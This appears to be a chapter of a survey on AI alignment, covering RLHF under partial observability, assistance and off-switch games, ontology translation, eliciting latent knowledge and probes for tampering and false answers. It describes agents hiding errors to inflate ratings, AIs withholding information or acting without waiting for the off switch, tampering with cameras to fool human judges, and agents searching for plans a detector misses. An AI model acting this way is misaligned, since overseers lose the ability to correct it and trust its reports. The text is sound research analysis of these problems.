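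| Task and chance of success | What the rater believes after silence | Best action | What standard RLHF learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Try and show errors (2.5) | Try and hide errors (2.0) |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Don't try (0) | Try and show errors (−3.5) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% chance of success | Try with the ordinary log (2.0) | Don't try (0) |
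| NumPy, 50% | 10% chance of success | Try with the ordinary log (2.0) | Try with the long log (1.5) |

The first agent shows deceptive inflation. The second agent should stop, but its suspicious rater would take stopping as a sign of a hidden failure and score it −5.4 on average. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and so is the fourth agent's use of the long log. The third agent shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It gets credit for installations it never attempted, and it avoids the successes that the rater would have slightly undervalued.

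Ten training runs gave the same result in every case. When the researchers varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties, the CUDA agent switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy agent also behaved as predicted, except in four settings. The raters were simulated and followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so the experiments confirm the calculation but don't show how often real raters hold such beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider the Boltzmann assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

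### Correcting for the rater's belief

If the system knows what the rater believes, it can sometimes work backwards to what she wants. In the first installer example, her comparisons show that a clean log is worth 1.6 points more to her than an error message. The system knows that to her a clean log means an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure. If success is worth $x$ and failure $y$, then

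$$(0.8x+0.2y)-y=1.6,\quad\text{so}\quad x-y=\frac{1.6}{0.8}=2$$

This is the true difference between 1 and −1. Both versions of the installer succeed equally often, so the system can now infer that they have the same value.

The calculation assumes that a hidden failure is exactly as bad as a visible one. If a hidden failure can instead have its own value $z$, the system can learn only that $0.8x+0.2z=0.6$ from the ratings, where $x$ is the value of a success, because the rater cannot tell whether a clean log means a success or a hidden failure. The true values $x=1$ and $z=-1$ satisfy this equation, but so do $x=0.5$ and $z=1$. A system that adopted the second pair would prefer hidden failures to successes, and more ratings of logs could not correct this preference.

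Lang and colleagues describe this ambiguity exactly. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all the comparisons if and only if

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad BG'=0$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a return function that the rater's beliefs always average to zero. In the example, $G'$ could add 1 to every success and subtract 4 from every hidden failure, because $0.8\times1-0.2\times4=0$. $G'$ must also come from adding up rewards for individual states, which rules out many candidates. If nothing but $G'=0$ remains, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant.

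A system can sometimes learn the reward for each of two outcomes even when the rater can't tell them apart. In the NumPy task, the rater can't distinguish a quiet success from stopping early. But every state involved in stopping early also occurs in attempts that she can recognize, so the system can work out the reward for stopping and use it to calculate the reward for success. In the CUDA task, a success looks the same to her whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The system can learn only an average of the two rewards from her comparisons, so it could give an extremely high reward to successes with the messages off, and would then learn to switch them off.

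Lang and colleagues repeated the four experiments with a system that knew the rater's beliefs. It found the best action in three cases, whereas standard RLHF had found it in none. In the first CUDA case it still hid errors, because of the remaining ambiguity. The theory predicts ambiguity in the other CUDA case too, and they attribute the success there to luck. They also construct an example in which some return functions that fit the comparisons lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the rater's limited view.

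Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in $B$, the model of the rater's beliefs, causes only a limited error in the inferred return. In the installer example, a system that puts the rater's belief at 75% instead of 80% infers a difference of 2.13 instead of 2. But the limit depends on how much she can learn from her observations. If she gave success only a 5% chance after a clean log and the system assumed 10%, it would infer a difference of 1, half the true difference.

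### Helpful agents that hide information

In RLHF, the agent gains from giving the rater a false impression, because the rater's approval determines what it learns to do. An assistance game removes this incentive, because the human and the AI share one reward function, $R(s,a^H,a^A;\theta)$. Here $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^A$ are the human's and the AI's actions, and $\theta$ describes what the human wants, which the AI has to learn. In the partially observable version, each player receives separate signals about the state. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the highest average reward.

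*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which sharing the human's score makes an installer honest. The installer succeeds half the time and can choose whether to keep a log. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which scores 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it would score −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and scores 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success, for an average score of 0.5. The installer therefore keeps a log.

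However, Emmons and colleagues find that an AI with exactly the right objective may still hide information. They say an action interferes if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the state and the immediate reward. They identify three reasons for interference.

The first is that the AI may know something it can't tell the user. In their example, a user looks at a list of software versions and picks one to install. Only the AI knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software. If it can influence the user only by editing the list, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions. This incentive disappears if the AI has nothing private to communicate, or if it can tell the user everything it knows.

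A user who knows that the AI removes incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, accounting for what the human can infer from knowing the AI's policy. They prove that at least one best pair of policies always avoids this kind of interference. But that pair may require the human to treat her observations or choices as a code, which real users are unlikely to do.

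The second reason an AI might give a user false information is to find out what the user wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers that are both best for ordinary processing and differ only in the brand of processor. The AI will later have to choose between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics, and doesn't know which the user prefers. It can describe one of the present computers as a graphics machine and watch which one the user picks. If the right type is worth 10 points later and the right brand 1 point now, guessing the type earns 5 points on average, while the false description secures all 10 and loses at most 1. The false description is for the user's benefit, but the AI doesn't need it if messages can pass freely in both directions, because the user can then state a preference.

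Both remedies assume that messages take no effort and that each side understands the other. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this always holds in practice and expect interference to remain relevant even for AI systems that can send text. A ward nurse with thirty patients can't read everything the robot knows, so the robot has to leave something out of its summary.

The third reason is human error. A user has to choose between two settings, one of which is worth 0. The other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual would tell the user which setting is better and by how much, while a summary tells them only which is better, so they expect it to be worth 4. If the user follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, the average scores are

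$$\text{summary: }4\times0.982\approx3.93,\qquad\text{manual: }\tfrac12(1\times0.731)+\tfrac12(7\times0.999)\approx3.86$$

The summary does better because it makes every choice look important, and Boltzmann users make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Emmons and colleagues prove that such a game exists for every positive value of $\beta$, even when neither side has private information. But the result depends on how well the Boltzmann model describes people. Someone who has just read that one setting is better will probably choose it even if the difference is small. Long manuals may also confuse people for reasons this calculation doesn't include.

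Interference also differs from deception in these games, because a human who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though with less certainty than she could have had. In a simulated game about choosing products, Emmons and colleagues found that an AI with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere. Hiding a product let the AI pass on what it knew, but also destroyed information that only the human had.

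### Helpful agents that don't wait for permission

People may want to be able to switch an AI system off in case they have misjudged it. Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game, a simple assistance game. The AI can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off. The action is worth $u$ to both of them and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows $u$ and chooses rationally, waiting is at least as good as anything the AI could do by itself:

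$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(u,0)\right]\ge\max\left(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0\right)$$

For example, if $u$ is equally likely to be 2 or −1, acting earns 0.5 on average and waiting earns 1.

This result depends on the human knowing everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In its main example, an AI has some code that will delete files for a user. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

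| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the user learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the user agrees. The average payoff across both versions is 1. The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. This raises the average to $(3-1+0+5)/4=1.75$, the most the AI and user can achieve. The AI therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch even though the user is rational and shares its objective.

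Communication can remove this incentive. If the AI can tell the user which type of code it has, the user can make the whole decision and refuse in both bad cases, which gives an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it observes, or if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. Likewise, the AI never needs to defer if the human can communicate everything they observe, or if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's.

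Partial remedies can backfire. In another version of the game, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait, and the user should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the user sees the full number, the best average rises to 1.33, but only if the AI runs type A code without asking. If it always waited, the average would be 1.17. Here, giving the user more information makes the AI defer less. Giving the AI less information can have the same effect, and so can letting it send a few more messages, as long as it still can't communicate everything. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message changes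 the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

In all these games, more information or communication never lowers the best possible score. An AI that doesn't wait is also harmless by assumption, because it has the right objective apart from its uncertainty about facts and preferences. Designers mostly want an off switch in case the AI has the wrong objective, which the games exclude. They may reasonably accept a lower score in exchange for an AI that always waits. The games also last only one round, with a rational human and no penalty for asking.

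Both sets of results assume that people can take the AI's policy into account. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the AI's decision to wait reveals. Giving this human more information sometimes lowers the score, though giving the AI more still never does. The AI may then gain by keeping the human less informed, as in some of Emmons and colleagues' games.

### Modelling what people believe

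To correct for a rater's beliefs, a system needs a description of them. Lang and colleagues' matrix $B$ has an entry for every combination of a sequence of events and a possible observation, which nobody could write down for a complicated task. People also don't think about all possible sequences. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole.

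In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and rated it highly. A system with an accurate model of the raters' beliefs could treat those ratings as approval of grasping and continue to teach the hand to grasp.

In the model, each attempt $s$ has true features $\lambda_i(s)$, and the rater believes that what she observes has features $\epsilon_i(o)$. She gives feature $i$ a weight $r_i$, which the system has to learn. The true return and her rating use the same weights:

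$$G(s)=\sum_i r_i\,\lambda_i(s),\qquad \text{rating}(o)=\sum_i r_i\,\epsilon_i(o)$$

The rater's beliefs can be wrong even if she sees everything, for example because she can't follow a long proof or misses a flaw in a program.

Suppose a programmer values valid code at 3 points and a security hole at −5, but she rates a valid program at 3 because she misses its security hole. If she misses the hole in every program she rates, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes holes. Weights of −5 and 10 would both fit her ratings, but a weight of 10 would teach the system to add security holes. Now suppose she notices the hole in one other valid program and rates that program −2. The system can subtract 3 from −2 to find the weight of −5. If it also knows that she missed the hole in the first program, it can correct that program's value from 3 to −2. The system can correct her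 mistake as long as it knows about the mistake and some other rating reveals the missing weight.

In general, the ambiguity disappears if the system can build the true features of every possible attempt by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature lists that the rater believes in. Designers can therefore help by including examples that people can judge correctly. Prior knowledge about the weights can also help. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a system needs a child's ratings of four stories to learn the weights of four features, but three ratings are enough if it already knows that two of the weights are exact opposites.

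The system still needs to know the features and the rater's beliefs about them, and designers are unlikely to know either exactly. Lang and Forré therefore allow for a broader model that covers the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the true model can. If the broader model leaves no ambiguity, any weights in it that reproduce the ratings also give the right returns. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and usually more, so designers may need more varied ratings to remove it. A model with too few features can fail because it can't represent something the rater cares about.

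Lang and Forré suggest building such a broad model from a foundation model, a large AI system trained on varied data. Some research suggests that simple linear calculations can turn the internal activity of language models into features that people understand. If the same calculation could also turn the foundation model's representation of what a rater would believe into her actual beliefs, the broad model would cover her belief model, even if nobody had listed her features. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper doesn't test it. It would fail if the foundation model could detect a security hole in a program but couldn't predict that the rater would miss it.

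## Whether the intended state can be found inside the agent's model

Even if a foundation model contains everything a designer needs, she can use that information only if she can find it. Hibbard's model-based agents search a learned model for something that fits the designer's description of the goal. But a trained neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, adjusted until the network predicts well, and no part of it is labeled "the patient is in pain". To give such a system a state-based objective, someone has to link the human concept of pain to a pattern in the network's internal activity. The link can fail because the model's categories differ from people's, because further learning replaces those categories, or because no single variable in the model corresponds to pain.

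### When the model changes its categories

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes what happens when an agent adopts a new ontology while its goal still refers to the old one. In one example, an agent that learned classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal that depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent can't plan until it has translated its goal into the new ontology.

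A signal-based objective avoids this crisis, because the set of possible signals stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected that solution because the agent may manipulate its reward signal, and he looked for a systematic translation instead. Suppose the old model has a utility function $U_0$. For each state $s'$ of the new model, a map $\phi$ gives a probability for each old state $s$ that might correspond to it. The translated utility is the average:

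$$U_1(s')=\sum_s \phi(s\mid s')\,U_0(s)$$

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc added a second map in the opposite direction and required each model to be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar signals. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

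De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of its corridor changes from four squares to five. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The best map from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The right end therefore had a utility of 1 and every other square had 0, as most people would expect.

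The result would be less clear if the agent's goal were to stand in the third of the four squares. The same map would then give a utility of 1 to the fourth new square and about 0.5 to the middle one. The designer may or may not have wanted this, and we can't tell from the structure of the corridors.

A ward robot could face a similar choice. Its first model might have only "pain" and "no pain", while a better one separates the nerve signals sent by damaged tissue from the suffering they usually cause. A patient under anaesthetic can have the signals without the suffering. If the signals have similar effects on pulse and movement with or without suffering, a map that preserves predictions might translate both states as "pain", although the designer cared only about suffering. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it is too slow for large models. He suggested studying how people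 reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Values that depend on a person's own model

People's concepts can be wrong too. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) starts from the observation that human values are mostly about latent variables, which are things a person's model contains but the senses don't report directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone can want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out.

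A person may want ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, this wish makes sense within the person's model but refers to nothing outside it, so it is unclear what an AI should do about it. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model will make bad predictions wherever the person is mistaken. If the AI uses its own model instead, that model may not include the things the person values.

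Asking people for more judgements doesn't avoid the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a distant country, but few pictures show it. The person ranks a world low only when the pictures include mass graves, so the AI may learn that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. If the AI instead asked the person to rank its possible actions, the person would have to predict everything each action leads to, and their model of the world may not include the action at all. For example, someone in the Middle Ages couldn't have ranked plans that involve genetic engineering.

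Some concepts fall between trees and ghosts because they are mistaken but roughly track something real. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses an AI that knows about viruses and users who think "miasma", or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should agree that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern the users attribute to miasma. If a poisoner caused the illness, the AI should deny it, even though the users would draw the same conclusion from what they saw. This is a sensible rule for a concept that roughly tracks one cause, but it doesn't cover ghosts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might transfer their concern to honouring the dead, or drop it, and the right choice seems to depend on their other values.

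Wentworth concludes that the difficult part of learning human values is the pointers rather than the values. This is plausible when the goal is the happiness of strangers, but less convincing for the robot on the ward, which could locate both pain and alertness in its model and still not know how to weigh them.

### Concepts that different models share

In practice, different minds often form the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite this evidence and look for conditions that would guarantee that one mind's concepts can be translated into another's.

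They consider two models that make the same predictions about some observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Any large portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, but it gives no other information about the detailed state of a distant portion.

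Suppose a person's concept $\Lambda$ is natural, and a machine explains the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$ with its own variable $\Lambda'$. Wentworth and Lorell prove that $\Lambda'$ must then determine $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda=g(\Lambda')\quad\text{for some function }g$$

This is because $\Lambda'$ must contain all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, and redundancy makes $\Lambda$ part of that information. They also prove the converse. A machine could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent variable, so a person who wants a guarantee that holds for every possible machine needs a concept that each observation determines on its own, which is the redundancy condition. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result.

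Suppose a patient on the ward stays in the same condition all day and the alarm's errors are independent. Before any reading, the uncertainty about whether the patient is in pain is 0.88 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. One reading reduces it only to 0.55 bits on average, so pain isn't a natural latent of one morning reading and one evening reading. Ten readings reduce it to about 0.015 bits, so with ten in the morning and ten in the evening, either set nearly determines whether the patient is in pain. Any model that explains why the two sets agree must then contain almost all the information about pain.

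This is encouraging, but the guarantee applies only to what the observations have in common. If the alarm responds to movement, as in the example of the two drugs, the natural latent is movement, and a model could explain both sets of readings without a variable for pain. The observations would have to include something else that pain affects, such as what patients say once they can move again.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. Their theorem also assumes that the two models agree in their predictions and that both sides can divide the observations in the same way. Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it in a network. Many moral concepts probably fail the redundancy condition. For example, a hospital's refusal to treat someone might be unfair because of one sentence in an email,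 and nothing else in the records would reveal it.

### The vault and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center, turned the search for hidden information into a specific training problem. They imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its predictor uses a camera's video so far and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show. The AI searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to human judges.

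Some of those plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculation. This is latent knowledge, information that a system uses but doesn't include in its output. Christiano and colleagues call the task of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

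The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can't correctly label cases of tampering they don't understand, so they label only easy cases and hope that the reporter will generalize to harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator infers the diamond's state from the predictor's internal activity, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the plan and the video.

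| What happens in the vault | Used in training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it on camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree on every training case that people label correctly, so those labels can't favour the translator. Mistaken labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 100 of them wrong. A perfect translator is marked wrong on those 100, while a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and is marked right on every video. Adding more labels of the same kind would increase the simulator's advantage. If the AI then chooses plans that the simulator approves, it has the same incentive to fool people as before.

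The predictor may still contain information that its camera cannot capture. In the two-drug example, a model that has also learned pharmacology could represent the difference that the alarm misses, and a direct translator would report it. However, it is difficult to make training produce a direct translator.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which one person proposes a training method and another tries to describe a possible world where the method produces a bad reporter. The counterexample only has to be coherent, so it shows that a method could fail but not how likely it is to fail. To keep the cases simple, they assume both the predictor and its users reason with networks of probabilities.

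One remedy is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool people watching the video, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but a viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. In training, a reporter that simulates this viewer gives the wrong answer, while a translator gives the right one.

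The counterexample is a better simulator that uses only human concepts but reasons with them more thoroughly than any viewer does. It therefore checks all 100 weaknesses and matches the operator's labels. It fails later, when the AI exploits a physical effect in the camera's transistors that no human concept covers.

Designers could use AI assistants to expand human understanding, but training a network might produce predictive knowledge much more efficiently than any process that also explains it to people. They could instead have people adopt whatever model predicts best, but that model might contain nothing recognizable as a diamond. The users would then face de Blanc's crisis themselves and could label only the video.

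Another remedy keeps the labels unchanged and penalizes a reporter for reading late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor presumably computes where the diamond is before it computes what the camera will show. Suppose a thief puts a false picture in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and much later the picture tears. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether a person will be able to see the tear. Training should therefore favour the translator if it penalizes both the reporter's own computation and all the computation that produced what the reporter reads.

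This fails if people's conclusions become predictable before the facts do. For example, a thief might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond for ever, then go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain that the thief will take it. A bad reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it can prove either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. It sometimes finishes before the translator, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

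Penalizing complicated reporters has a similar weakness. The translator may get longer as the predictor's model grows, while the simulator needs only a fixed-length description of how people think, so the penalty could favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues still thought several of these penalties had made the simplest counterexample harder to construct. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. Experiments since then have mostly addressed the more modest question of whether ordinary methods work on existing models.

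### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four sets of test cases with the structure of the vault problem. Each case comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted set, the measurements are always right. In a larger untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome didn't occur, which the researchers call a fake positive. A detector has to tell fake positives from real positives without being told the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

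In the simplest version, each case is a short computer program. A list called a vault starts with a diamond in it, and lines of code act as a protector and a robber. The three measurements are the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness of any item, and a printed description of the contents. A program can fake all three, for instance by leaving a hard rock in the vault and rewriting the functions that report shine and contents. The training data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted programs were fake positives.

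Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements, then used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One technique relies on failed tampering, which has probably occurred when some measurements indicate a diamond and others don't. The researchers trained a probe to recognize these inconsistent cases, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. They scored each technique by how often it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

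| Test cases | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with a diamond | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | The probe for failed tampering did best, but far from perfectly |
| Texts edited under a list of conditions | Three properties of the edited text | The same probe beat the baselines but fell well short of one trained on true answers |
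| Programs that may contain errors | Results of test cases | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

It is unclear how successful the best techniques were on the diamond programs, because the paper describes them in one place as close to a probe trained on true answers and in another as not close. Relying on easy cases can also fail. On the stories, a probe trained only on the trusted ones did worse than chance, so it tended to prefer the fakes.

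The last two sets contain no cases where a failed attempt leaves strong evidence, which may explain the weaker results. Roger and colleagues also wrote or generated all the tampering in advance, and no AI was trying to avoid detection. A detector that works on a fixed set of examples may fail once an agent searches for plans the detector will approve.

### Probes on models that give false answers

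In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 "quirky" models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the question and to make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". They made these by training eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions. With addition problems, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 83 as the answer to 31 + 42.

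The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's questions, where the two differ. Probes on the middle layers of the network mostly still matched the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

To measure success, Mallen and colleagues compared each probe with a low benchmark, trained to reproduce Bob's errors, and a high one, trained on Alice's correct answers:

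$$\text{share of gap recovered}=\frac{\text{probe's score}-\text{low benchmark}}{\text{high benchmark}-\text{low benchmark}}$$

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, against a low benchmark of 0.53 and a high benchmark of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. A separate detector, fitted only to Alice's easy questions, flagged Bob's hard questions as unusual with a score of 0.95.

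Methods that need few or no labels did less well, though they would be especially useful where people can't supply correct labels. One looks for a pattern in the network that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions.

These results are good evidence against the most pessimistic expectation, that a probe trained on easy cases will just follow the model's output. They provide much less evidence about the human simulator. Bob's errors don't match the labels for Alice's questions, so a probe that learned Bob's way of thinking would have done badly in training. But a probe that learned what a careful person would conclude would have done well in both training and the test, because careful people can answer questions about addition and capital cities. The experiment therefore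 can't distinguish such a probe from a direct translator. Doing so would require questions on which the model is right and even careful people are wrong, and the researchers would then need another way to obtain the true answers.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recently, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They could recover the word by questioning the model and with tools that read its internal activity. One such tool, the logit lens, treats the activity of a middle layer as if it were the last layer's and lists the words it would produce. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

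The group's next study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), tested techniques on three families of models that act on a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One, for example, behaves as if it knows the user is female but, when asked, says it doesn't know the user's gender. The researchers judged each technique by whether it helped another language model guess the secret. Many techniques that read internal activity or changed the conversation improved on simple baselines. The best results in all three settings came from prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue.

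Prefilling is convenient because it requires no access to the network's internals. For the vault, however, it would produce more text, which could still be what a person would say after watching the video. Prefilling reveals a secret that the model can already put into words, but the ELK problem includes knowledge that may be hard to express that way.

Other work aims to produce that translation. The earlier methods LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a separate model to interpret a network's activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the same model, so that the persona can draw on the model's internal states when it answers. The persona too could learn to give the answers its trainers expect, so whether this method avoids the human simulator depends on how the persona is trained.

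*MechELK* (2026) first locates network activity that seems to carry a piece of knowledge. It then intervenes on that activity to check that the correlation is not a coincidence, and finally elicits the knowledge without changing the network's weights. The preprint reports that this identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases in which the model's output is wrong or evasive.

That rate would be useful for an audit, but it would not make it safe for an agent to search for plans that the detector approves. Suppose a detector in the vault caught 78.3% of tampering plans and its misses were independent. An agent that considered ten such plans would have a 91% chance of finding at least one that the detector missed:

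$$1-0.783^{10}\approx0.91$$

Designers can reduce this danger by using the detector to check a finished system instead of making the detector's approval the agent's goal. An agent that gains nothing from fooling the detector has no reason to look for errors in it.

### From a diamond to a moral concept

If these methods become reliable, they will help with the factual part of a moral objective. A designer could use them to check whether the patient is in pain, whether a drug has stopped the patient from moving without relieving the pain, or whether somebody has muted the alarm. The answers don't depend on what the nurse believes, and researchers can test a probe on patients whose condition they later establish in some other way.

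A probe for "this treatment is wrong" is much harder to test. Its labels would come from people's moral judgements, so the simulator's answer to any training question would be correct by definition. Someone can eventually open the vault and discover that the reporter was mistaken about the diamond, but no comparable inspection exists for wrongness. Researchers could train a probe on one generation's judgements and test it on cases about which the next generation changed its mind, but the probe might succeed only because it had learned to predict opinion.

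The model may also contain no such variable. Representing what people call wrong helps a network predict text, because what they call wrong affects what they write. If Harman is right that moral facts explain no observations, also representing wrongness itself would not improve the predictions. If naturalists are right that moral facts are natural facts, the network may represent them, but the designer still has to know which natural facts are the moral ones before she can point to them.

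Christiano and colleagues limit their problem for related reasons. They want answers only to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. Asking how good the consequences of an action are is, in their words, "way outside the scope". They hope to manage without that question by letting people delegate:

1. The AI predicts the futures that its possible actions could lead to, including what would happen to the user over the next day.
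2. The user asks factual questions about those futures, such as whether they had food and whether anyone tampered with their brain, and picks the future self they would most trust to decide.
3. That future self picks a later one in the same way, and the process repeats many times.
4. The AI chooses its action according to what the last person in the chain would think of it.

The whole chain takes place in the AI's predictions, so nobody has to wait for it to finish. The reporter provides facts, and the moral judgement comes from people who have had time to learn and reflect.

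Small errors could build up along the chain. If each choice had an independent 1% chance of going wrong and nobody corrected mistakes, a chain of 100 choices would be free of mistakes only 37% of the time. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because each day's choices affect who they will be the next day. That answer is fair for someone who grows up among other people, but it is weaker if the AI can also influence the person at every step. The user must then decide whether a persuasive argument from the AI is help or manipulation, and a factual report of what the AI did won't answer that question.

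## Whether trained systems pursue the signal or what it stands for

Designers write an objective directly into the ideal agents that face the delusion box, but not into a trained neural network. Training adjusts the network until its behaviour earns high scores, so the finished system may pursue the score, the thing its designers meant the score to measure, or neither. Suppose a hospital robot learns to give painkillers because a quiet alarm earns it points. Its goal could be a quiet alarm or a comfortable patient, or it might only have a habit of giving painkillers when the alarm sounds.

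### Reward as a source of habits

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which make actions more probable when high reward follows them. In the simplest version, an agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and earns reward $r$, and the training program then changes the network's parameters $\theta$:

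$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

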